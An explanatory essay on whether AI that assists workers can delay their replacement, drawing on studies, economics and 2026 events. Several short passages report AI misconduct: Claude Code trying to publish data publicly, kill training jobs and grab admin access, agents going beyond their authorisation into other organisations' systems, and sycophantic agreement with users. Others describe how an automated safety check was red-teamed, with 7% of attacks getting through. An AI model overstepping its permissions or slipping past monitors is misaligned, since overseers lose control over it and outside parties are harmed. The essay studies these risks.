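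Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who submitted feedback could explain this. If people like being agreed with, companies that compete for satisfied customers have little reason to stop their models from agreeing. The researchers tested one model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that its scores neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

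The paper's larger concern is that successful human-AI teams could drift away from human values. For example, every patent examiner might have an assistant that leans slightly toward granting patents. If each examiner accepted most of its suggestions, the office would grant more patents even though nobody chose that policy and no single decision looked unreasonable. Other countries might then copy the office because it is also faster. Reviewing individual drafts would not reveal the drift, but comparing the office's decisions with those of examiners who work without the assistant might.

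This remains a conjecture. The study measured private conversations, not teams at work, and it found the lowest rates in technical fields, where much professional use is. Its classifiers looked for signs that are clearest in personal matters, such as a user asking whether she is a good person, so they would probably have missed a slight bias across thousands of official decisions.

### The same model as assistant and agent

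People can lose control through drift or inattention without the AI system resisting them. Loss of control in the narrow sense involves a system that does resist, and limiting its autonomy helps mainly by giving it fewer opportunities to do so.

Some ordinary mishaps inside Anthropic show how those opportunities arise. When Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public website instead. Another time, it tried to shut down processes in a way that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. When asked to set up read-only access to billing records, it chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that the automated check stopped all three. A chatbot that could only write text could not have done any of these things itself. But it could have recommended them, and judging by the testers' record,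 a tired user might have agreed.

As people approve fewer actions themselves, control depends more on AI checks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour, and the check still missed 7% of them after improvements. The examples were deliberately difficult, so the rate in normal use may be lower. But if each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, at least one of ten would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). Anthropic limits repeated attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The user has then been warned that something is wrong, and may read more carefully than the testers, who had no warning.

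Augmentation describes how a model is used, so restricting autonomy in one workplace does not change the model itself. Claude answers questions in a chat window, but as Claude Code it can also work for hours by itself. A Claude Code user can press two keys to switch from approving actions to letting the automated check approve them. Even if every patent office used AI only as a search tool, the models behind those tools could still have the capability and propensity to act dangerously as agents, and somebody else could give them the opportunity.

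In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their agents had gone beyond what the companies authorised, in some cases reaching other organisations' computer systems. These incidents arose largely in the companies' own tests and training, not in work for customers, so a rule that employers must use AI to assist their staff would not have prevented them. The developers' own staff needed information, time and a reason to intervene.

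A company could not avoid such tests by selling only assistants. It would still need to know what its model might do if a customer or a thief ran it as an agent, and finding out means letting the model act, at least in a closed environment. Augmentation would reduce this danger only if it changed which models companies train, not just how they sell them. If companies expected to earn little from agents, they would have less reason to train models to do long tasks without supervision, and the models might become less capable of acting alone. The non-agentic systems that Bengio proposes go further, since they are meant to have no goals in any setting.

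## Whether people keep adding something to AI's work

Companies have more reason to build agents that work alone if a human partner adds nothing to the agents' work. The argument that augmentation is a passing phase assumes that people will eventually add nothing in most jobs. Researchers can test whether a person adds something to a particular task by comparing the results of the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The person and the AI are complementary if they do better together than either does alone, in which case an employer who drops either one gets worse work.

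Claims about AI assistants usually rely on an easier test, which is whether people do better with AI than without it. Suppose a patent examiner working alone decides 80% of applications correctly, an AI agent working alone decides 90% correctly, and the examiner with the agent's advice decides 85% correctly. The examiner does better with the agent's advice, but the patent office would make fewer mistakes if the agent decided alone.

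To add something, she has to know when to overrule the agent. If every decision is simply to grant or refuse, and the two of them make mistakes independently, they are both right on 72% of applications and both wrong on 2%. They disagree on the other 26%. If she settles a fraction p of the disagreements correctly, the share of correct decisions is:

0.72 + 0.26p

This is above 90% only if she settles more than 69% of the disagreements correctly. If the agent improves until it is right 99% of the time, she has to settle more than 96% of them correctly to improve on the agent, and settling all of them correctly would add only 0.8 percentage points. So as the agent gets better, she can add less, and she needs better judgment to add anything. She can add even less if she tends to make the same mistakes as the agent.

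The test covers only the quality of the work, not what the examiner costs or whether the law requires her.

### Chess

Chess players have worked with machines for longer than most people, including machines that can beat them. In 1997, the IBM computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played another grandmaster, Veselin Topalov, at "advanced chess", in which each player consulted a computer during the game. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

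In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with their own computers, but two American amateurs won, using three ordinary machines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a powerful machine alone and, more surprisingly, a strong player who worked less well with a machine. According to *The Rise and Fall*, an online account of these human-computer teams, or "centaurs", the people chose openings that suited their chess programs, known as engines, and decided which engine to follow when several disagreed.

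Engines were already better than people by then. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* puts the end of any real contest between the best human and an engine at about 2005. So for some years, a person could improve the play of an engine that would easily have beaten her. This is good evidence that people don't become useless as soon as AI surpasses them. But human-engine teams needed time to think. In the freestyle events that *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* examines, each side had 60 to 90 minutes, plus 15 or 30 seconds per move.

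Centaurs, or teams of a person and a chess engine, still compete in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to choose a move. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship in 2022. An article excerpted on Slashdot reports that 119 of the championship's 136 games were draws, because an opponent who can defend with an engine is nearly impossible to beat. Human error decided some of the other 17 games, so in those the person made the team worse.

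Some correspondence chess players say they can still help. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, one player describes preparing new opening moves before a game began, including a human-inspired one on move 12 against the reigning Russian correspondence champion. In the online discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player recommends finding a mistake in a published opening book and steering the opponent into it, since engines can't easily spot such mistakes. The same player concedes that human-AI teams are much slower than AI alone.

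None of this shows that a centaur can still beat an engine working alone, because the opponents in these games are centaurs too. A better test would match Edwards and his computers against the same computers operated by a novice who always played the engine's first choice. The games might well be a long series of draws. Edwards would then have added almost nothing, but partly because neither side can do better than a draw once both play well enough to get one.

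Most work has no such ceiling. Chess engines can also play millions of games against themselves and learn from a definite result each time, whereas a patent office can't replay an application to find out which decision was right. Human partners may therefore last longer in other work than in chess. But professional chess players now make their living mainly from games that ban computer help, so their jobs depend on a rule and on an audience that wants to watch people.

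### Experiments with people and AI

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone applied the complementarity test to 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs did better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

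Most of those experiments used older AI that classified or predicted things. In October 2026, the same researchers published a new analysis limited to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found the experiments and extracted the numbers, producing 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives both analyses in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary within an experiment.

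| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, but human-AI pairs fail the complementarity test on average in both. The loss is larger in 2026, but the tasks and participants also changed, so this doesn't show that people are becoming a greater hindrance.

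In the newer analysis, people gained a lot from AI where the AI alone was better than they were, and much less where it was worse. A large gain from an assistant can therefore be a bad sign for the person using it, because it tends to occur on tasks that the AI could do better without her. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This fits the patent example. An examiner who second-guesses the agent's every decision has to be right about most of the disagreements to add anything, but one who phones the applicant while the agent searches doesn't compete with it. The researchers describe these patterns as exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

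Only 171 of the 1,955 results include AI working alone. The comparison leaves out work that AI can't yet do from start to finish, because researchers can't measure AI alone on it. Comparing the pair with whichever partner scored higher in each experiment also biases the result slightly against the pair, since one partner sometimes scores higher by luck. On the other hand, the analysis covers only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so it probably understates what current AI can do alone. The results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

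Trials in single professions often don't include a group in which AI works alone. In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six legal assignments and found that AI tools made them much faster and usually improved their work. This shows that the tools helped the students, but not whether the students added anything to what the tools would have produced alone. The same year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. They were using tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer occur, but their misjudgment is a reason to distrust surveys on the subject.

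Andrew Bean and colleagues tested AI both alone and with human users in a medical experiment they reported in 2025. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. One reason was that the people using the models often left out details the model needed. The participants were not doctors, who would know which details to give.

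### How people choose to work with AI

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves how much to hand over. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks their choices over time. The report that Anthropic (2026) published in January includes these shares for its chat service:

| Month | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

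In August 2025, automation seemed to be overtaking augmentation, mostly because more people were giving Claude a whole task with little further discussion. By November, augmentation was ahead again. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, encouraged people to collaborate. Anthropic had also switched to a newer model to sort the conversations. It says such changes usually have modest effects, but the shifts in the table are modest too, so the switch could explain some of them. Anthropic still thinks the underlying trend is toward automation, because automation's share was higher in November than in January. By February 2026, according to PPC Land, augmentation had edged up to 53%.

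Businesses that connect Claude to their own software through an API use it differently. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of this use as automation, and the share was still about three-quarters that November. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) then found that the share had fallen sharply. But programmers had been moving their work from the chat service to Claude Code, which splits a job into many small requests that appear in the index as separate tasks. A single request may not show whether a person was directing the whole job.

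This migration makes the trend hard to interpret. If the chat service and the API handled equal amounts of work, and 50% and 75% of it were automated respectively, the overall automated share would be 62.5%. If the API's volume then tripled while the automated shares fell to 47% and 70%, the overall share would rise to about 64%. Each service would look more collaborative, although people would be handing over more of their work overall.

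For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic changed its methods again and focused on how much Claude decides for itself, rated from 1 to 5. Claude Code averages 0.37 points higher than the chat service and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more to Claude Code on the same kinds of task. A blog post typically takes 13 exchanges with Claude in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The difference remains when the products run the same model, so how much people contribute depends partly on how a company designs its product, as defenders of augmentation claim.

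The index also allows a rough comparison of AI working with and without continuing human help. In the November 2025 data, Claude's success rate on single API requests fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chat, the trend line reaches 50% at about 19 hours, beyond most of the data. Anthropic suggests the difference arises because people in chat break long tasks into steps and correct mistakes as they go. If so, they add a great deal to the AI's work. The comparison is limited, though, because users choose which tasks to bring to each service, and Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded and how long a person would have needed.

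### How long a task AI can finish alone

METR has a more controlled measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR calculates it by testing systems on tasks that people have also done, and calculates a stricter version for 80% success. In April 2025, Drago and Laine used METR's trend to estimate how long augmented people might stay ahead. They wrote that AI would need almost seven years to do month-long tasks at 80% reliability, and almost nine years to do year-long tasks.

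At the time, the best model's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, and horizons were doubling roughly every seven months. Drago and Laine's figures match that trend if a month means 720 hours, counting nights and weekends, but a working month is about 167 hours. Going from 15 minutes to 167 hours takes a little over nine doublings, or about five and a half years, so even on the trend they used, the date should have been about late 2030.

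Horizons have grown faster since. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that week is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is about a quarter as long, as it was in early 2025, then an 80% horizon of one working month is about four doublings away. By this rough calculation, AI would reach it in early 2028.

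Drago and Laine warned that breakthroughs would probably speed things up. They also expected AI to take longer to master vague tasks that depend on context and are hard to judge, and METR's update supports this expectation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively when a computer can check each answer, as in coding and mathematics. Such training is much harder when the answer is a choice of research direction that may take years to prove right or wrong. These are only a few tasks, though, and models may improve at them once developers find a way to train for them.

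The tasks in people's work are also messier than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. He finds that, at 80% success, the length of task OpenAI's systems could handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Part of that gap could come from staff giving better models harder work, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that an AI that can complete METR's week-long tasks can do a week of someone's job.

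Even an accurate time horizon measures only what AI can do alone. If an agent fails at half of all week-long tasks, a person who could recognise those failures early would be useful.

### AI research with and without researchers

AI companies have the best models and the strongest motive to use them fully, so their research is an early sign of how long people will remain useful. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, and it did none of the work without them.

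OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents also still need people. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that took 4 to 8 hours. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure, which counts work that Claude leads under supervision, because a supervisor may step in many times. OpenAI's figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those that failed even with help. Each company produced its own figure, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

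METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it is very unsure of that number. Anthropic staff told METR that the progress came mainly from AI helping researchers, not yet from AI working alone.

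This is a problem for the plan to use augmentation to gain time. At Anthropic, AI that assists people is speeding up the development of AI that may not need them. A hospital or patent office could gain some years by choosing AI that assists its staff, but an AI laboratory that does the same may shorten the time everyone else has. Drago and Laine's strategy would therefore have to treat AI research differently from other work.

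The amount of time at stake is very uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI by itself, less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding and had changed its mind several times. Its measure of progress also relies on tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Outsiders can't judge how much of the research still depends on human judgment that AI has not learned.

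### Checking the work

If AI does most of the work, people could still be needed to check it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by the economist Christian Catalini and colleagues, treats this checking as the main limit on the safe use of agents, because an agent's work has its full value only if someone can verify it. Chatbots and image generators spread early because checking their output took almost no effort. Anyone can see whether a picture looks right. More computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying longer tasks rises when mistakes take longer to appear and few experts can recognise them. For example, a patent may look sound for ten years until a court examines it.

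On this account, experts who can verify AI's work should become scarce and well paid. But Catalini and colleagues argue that the pressure to automate leads firms to deploy unverified work rather than wait for these experts, so hidden risks build up. The experts' high pay also gives firms a reason to skip verification, much as the software company's engineers merged more code without review once reviewers ran out of time.

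Checking would also employ far fewer people than doing the work, unless there were much more of it. Take a patent office with 100 examiners whose work passes to agents. The number of people it needs to check the agents is:

100 × (time to check ÷ time to do) × share checked × growth in applications

Suppose 100 people in an office decide applications, and AI takes over the decisions. If checking a decision takes a tenth as long as making it, the office needs 10 people to check every decision, or two to check one in five. Applications would have to increase tenfold to keep all 100 people busy, even if every decision were checked. More people would keep their jobs if checking took nearly as long as deciding, but the office would then save the most by not checking.

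Anthropic's staff are already doing more work to supervise AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively with employees worked six hours for each hour the employees worked. It also reports that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* adds that setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. It also reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person.

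That waiting shows how much the agents still depend on people and how much the company could gain by removing those people. If the agents could work through all of that time, each session could contain up to five times as much work. Some of the waiting may be harmless, as when an employee leaves a session open over lunch, but the rest gives Anthropic a strong incentive to build agents that ask people for less.

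Anthropic's safety monitoring shows how few people can end up checking what AI does. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further review. AI did most of that review too, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. If each case took a full working day, ten people could handle them all.

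Those ten would need to be very good, and it is unclear where their successors would learn the job. Business Today reports that junior staff have fallen from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires. People usually learn to recognise bad work by doing the work themselves. If other companies also hire fewer beginners, the human role could disappear for lack of qualified people, even if it were still useful.

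### Knowing the situation and choosing the goal

People may also contribute tacit knowledge that AI lacks. Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do. Estimates from people with at least 15 years' experience were about 10 percentage points lower than those from people in their first year of work. When asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often said that it lacked the judgment and awareness of context their work requires. Experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

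Experienced workers may know their jobs better than the researchers who rate tasks from a list. They also have an obvious reason to believe that their experience is hard to replace. But they and beginners expect about the same increase over the next year in the share of their tasks that AI can do. In *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse* (2026), McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, points out that there is still no job in which AI systematically handles every task. A job can survive with a few human tasks left in it, though an employer may combine what is left of several jobs into one.

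Unlike people's other contributions, choosing goals can't be judged by the complementarity test. Researchers can measure whether an agent searches patents better than an examiner, but they need a goal to judge by before they can say it chooses better goals. Drago and Laine compare the human role to that of a chief executive, who matters to a company even if other employees are better at each of her tasks. On this view, people could direct AI systems that are better than them at every task.

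The comparison also shows the limits of the idea, since a company has only one chief executive. An organisation needs only a few people to set its goals, most likely those who already own or run it. A patent office, for example, might need one director to decide how strict to be about granting patents, but no examiners. Everyone else can set goals for their own AI systems, but nobody has to pay them for that.

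## Whether competition can be held back

A person can improve AI's work and still lose her job, because her employer counts only the part of her contribution that saves it money. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent to decide claims and pays a reviewer $40 to check each decision. She catches 60% of the agent's errors. An error that gets through, such as refusing a valid claim, costs the company $5,000 in appeals and lost customers. On an average case, her review saves the company:

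error rate × share of errors she catches × cost of an error to the company

If the agent gets 2% of cases wrong, she saves the company 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000, or $60 a case, so it keeps her. If a better agent gets 0.5% wrong, she saves $15 a case and the company drops her. The company breaks even on her at an error rate of about 1.3%.

A wrongly refused claim may also cost the customer $15,000, for example if he has to pay for his own operation. Each error then does $20,000 of harm in total, and at an error rate of 0.5% the reviewer prevents $60 of harm per case for $40. The company saves only $15 of that, so it has no financial reason to keep her. If the law made the company liable for the full $20,000, its saving would return to $60 and it would keep her. Without such a law, a conscientious insurer that kept her anyway would lose $25 on each case, and a competitor without reviewers could charge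 lower premiums.

Liability rewards a company for preventing errors, whoever or whatever prevents them. If the insurer buys a cheap automated check that also catches 60% of errors, only 0.2% of decisions are still wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of those saves $24, so the insurer drops her even though it is fully liable. It would also drop her if she stopped reading carefully. Even without the automated check, she would save only about $14 if she caught errors as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, about 14% of the time.

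### Benefits that no company pays for

Even under full liability, a company bears only part of the loss from a very large disaster, because it can't pay more than it owns. Suppose an AI agent helps run power grids, and each case that a human reviews lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a billion. Each review is then worth $100 to society, but at most $1 to a company with assets of $1 billion, since any larger claim would bankrupt it. Many companies may also use the same model, so one fault could affect them all at once, when nobody has spare staff to take over.

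Liability also doesn't cover what the public loses when people lose leverage. The insurer's reviewers pay taxes, maintain the skill of judging a claim, and could refuse an order to reject claims from the government's critics. People's influence over the state barely changes if one company dismisses its reviewers, but it could fall a lot if nearly every company does. No customer pays a higher premium to prevent that loss, and no court awards damages for it. So companies may replace people too early even if they pay for every error they make.

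Nobody has estimated that public value, so it is hard to say how much too early this happens. The insurer's customers also pay for the reviewer. If a review cost $40 and prevented only $5 of harm, they would be paying mainly for a political benefit that they might get more cheaply in another way.

### Policies that change the calculation

Most of the nine policy directions that Acemoglu and colleagues propose would affect the insurer's decision only indirectly.

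| Policy direction | Possible effect on the decision to keep a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Use public spending on health care and education to shape AI | A public payer can cover the cost of human work |
| Build AI expertise in government | Helps officials carry out the other policies |
| Fund research on collaboration between people and AI | She catches more errors or works faster |
| Award prizes for good tools | She catches more errors or works faster |
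| Tax labour and software more equally | She costs less compared with the agent |
| Enforce competition law | More developers offer tools designed for workers |
| Give workers a say in how employers use AI | Dismissing her becomes slower or more expensive |
| Protect workers' expertise from unpaid copying | The agent costs more to train |
| Loosen occupational licensing | More people can do her job, which lowers its cost |

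Equal taxation would help only modestly. If it cut the cost of a review from $40 to $30, the break-even error rate would fall from 1.3% to 1%, so the insurer would keep its reviewer a little longer. It would still drop her at an error rate of 0.5%, where each review saves only $15. Better tools could help more. If a tool doubled her speed, cutting the cost of a review to $20, and raised the share of errors she caught to 90%, each review would save $22.50 and she would keep her job. But the insurer would need half as many hours of review.

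Public spending has the most direct effect, because a government can pay for the work it wants people to do. Acemoglu and colleagues report that government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion spent on US health care in 2023, and that public money covers about 92% of spending on schools. A 2009 federal law rewarded hospitals that adopted electronic health records and penalised those that didn't. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that public insurers could similarly pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools.

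Competition between hospitals does not undermine such a payment, because they can all claim it. But taxpayers have the same reason as the insurer to question whether the reviewer is worth $40. Officials would also have to decide which tools deserve support, and Tadepalli doubts they can.

Public grants and prizes compete with a much larger private effort. The US federal government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues think is enough to make a difference. They acknowledge that industry now dominates the field, having hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They prefer prizes to ordinary contracts because public money can protect bad ideas from competition. China subsidises many rival firms and lets most of them fail, but the economists doubt that so many publicly funded failures would be politically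 acceptable in the United States.

Loosening licensing could let more people do valuable work, but it could also weaken one of the few existing rules that keep machines out of some jobs. Nurse practitioners with good tools could do some of the work that the law reserves for doctors, though each doctor would then have less bargaining power. Acemoglu and colleagues complain that the American Medical Association has resisted this change for decades. A legislature can let nurses prescribe without letting software prescribe, but once it reopens the question, software companies will probably ask for the same permission.

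The debate about AI law now also includes liability, which is not among the nine directions. In passages that Zvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with safety regulations. He adds that liability alone is not enough.

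Under a rule of that kind, the insurer's decision would depend on what a court considers reasonable. American judges sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. An insurer that dropped a $40 review that prevents $60 of harm would therefore be liable. An insurer with a good automated check might not be liable for dropping it, because the review would then prevent only $24 of harm.

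### Laws that require a person

A legislature can also require human oversight instead of leaving the decision to companies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

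This duty addresses several reasons why human reviewers fail, but it does not generally require anyone to check every case. If a person reviews one decision in a hundred and each review costs $40, oversight costs an average of 40 cents per decision. The law could therefore preserve some control over AI while protecting very few jobs.

The duty was due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. European legislators have postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because technical standards were not ready and partly to reduce the burden on business. During the 16-month delay for hiring and lending, the length of task that AI can finish alone would grow about twentyfold at the pace METR reported in November. The duty may therefore first apply to much more capable systems than its drafters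 had in mind.

California's 2026 measure against AI-only firing decisions is narrower. It targets employers who dismiss someone solely because an automated system recommended it. This could protect a delivery driver whose app wrongly records a traffic delay as poor performance. But employers would still be free to automate the work itself, so the measure would not protect an insurance reviewer if a human manager decided to replace her with an AI agent.

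### Jobs that outlasted the need for them

Rules and customs have sometimes kept people in jobs for decades after machines could do much of the work. In the 1950s, a long-distance airliner could carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airlines stopped needing the navigator and radio operator as radios and navigation equipment improved. Flight engineers lasted longer, partly because American rules had required one on four-engined airliners above a certain weight since 1948. In 1965, regulators replaced that rule with one based on the crew's workload, which allowed new short-haul jets to fly with a cockpit crew of two.

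The pilots' union persuaded some airlines to put a third person in the cockpit of the Boeing 737, which Boeing had designed for two. A presidential task force concluded in 1981 that a crew of two was safe, and the union dropped its demand. Airliners have kept two pilots since. In 2025, Europe's aviation safety agency studied whether one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. It could not show that, with current cockpits, this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

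Railway firemen stayed on with even less to do. Their main task was tending a steam engine's fire, but a 1937 agreement kept them on many American diesel locomotives, which have no fire. The railways argued that the job was pointless, and Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration in 1963. The arbitrators let the railways eliminate most firemen's jobs on freight trains. Later agreements phased out the rest, largely as people retired, and the job had nearly disappeared by the mid-1980s.

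London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drive themselves between stations, but an operator still sits in the cab, works the doors and starts the train. London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 without drivers, although a member of staff travels on board. Paris converted its oldest metro line, which had drivers for more than a century, to driverless operation by the end of 2012.

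These jobs lasted about 20 to 60 years after technology first made the need for them doubtful, which would be more than enough time for Drago and Laine's plans. But they had advantages that an insurance reviewer's job lacks. Pilots and railway workers could stop traffic by striking. The 1948 rule applied to every American airline, so no domestic competitor could save money by ignoring it, and no competitor runs trains through a metro line's tunnels. Passengers also care whether someone is in the cockpit, but few ask who checked their insurance claim.

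The cases are also unrepresentative, because people remember the jobs that lasted. Most lift operator jobs, for example, disappeared without a long fight. The jobs that survived often shrank. The operator on the Victoria line can still halt a train, which gives her leverage, but she gets little practice at driving by hand. So a rule can preserve a job and the power to strike without preserving the skill that made the job necessary.

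### Limits as stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, but they think some could be important steps toward something more robust. Examples include requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI's autonomy in particular fields. They also say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

The insurance example shows why a limit on competition might only be temporary. Suppose the agent's error rate starts at 2% and halves every year. Without liability for the customer's loss, the company drops its reviewer after about seven months, when the rate falls below 1.3%. With full liability, the break-even rate is 0.33%, so the company still drops her, but about two years later.

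A law requiring the review would still apply as the error rate fell, but obeying it would cost the insurer more. At a 2% error rate, the insurer would have employed the reviewer anyway. At 0.01%, her work saves it 30 cents a case and costs $40, so it would gain nearly $40 a case from a loophole, a lenient inspector or a change in the law. Companies often win such changes by arguing that a rule is out of date, and here they might be right that the review no longer prevents many errors. To defend the rule, legislators would need another reason for it, such as the public value of human leverage, and would need to have stated that reason when they passed the law.

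International rivalry adds to the pressure much more for some kinds of work than for others. A country can require human review of every insurance claim on its territory and apply the rule to foreign insurers that sell there. The EU's AI Act already covers some foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. Hospitals, schools and railways are hard to move abroad. A company that exports software has no such protection, since its foreign customers can buy from a rival that employs fewer people.

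Rivalry between states is harder to contain with such rules. Kulveit and colleagues think the first countries to give AI more power over defence and economic planning may gain a lasting lead. A government that could accept slightly more expensive insurance indefinitely is much less likely to accept a slower army. They say limits on AI will therefore depend on international coordination that can survive growing pressure to defect.

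### Attempts to slow down in 2026

AI companies face a version of the insurer's problem, since a company that slows down to make its models safer may lose customers to one that doesn't. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its revised policy, it no longer promises to pause when competitors are close behind, which is what the argument from competition predicts.

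In August of that year, OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused more of the work on its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. So a leading company can pause on its own for a short time, at least after its own agents have caused alarm. But by late November, as Zvi notes in *AI #196*, OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google had released Gemini Neon.

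Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

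Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. Limits on pace are harder because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so some kinds of coordination would need government support. Acemoglu and colleagues want stricter enforcement of competition law to encourage tools that help workers, but this could also make an agreement to slow down harder to reach, since more companies would have to join it.

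The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal, but agreeing required nothing of them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that the pledges unsettled some startups that depend on these models.

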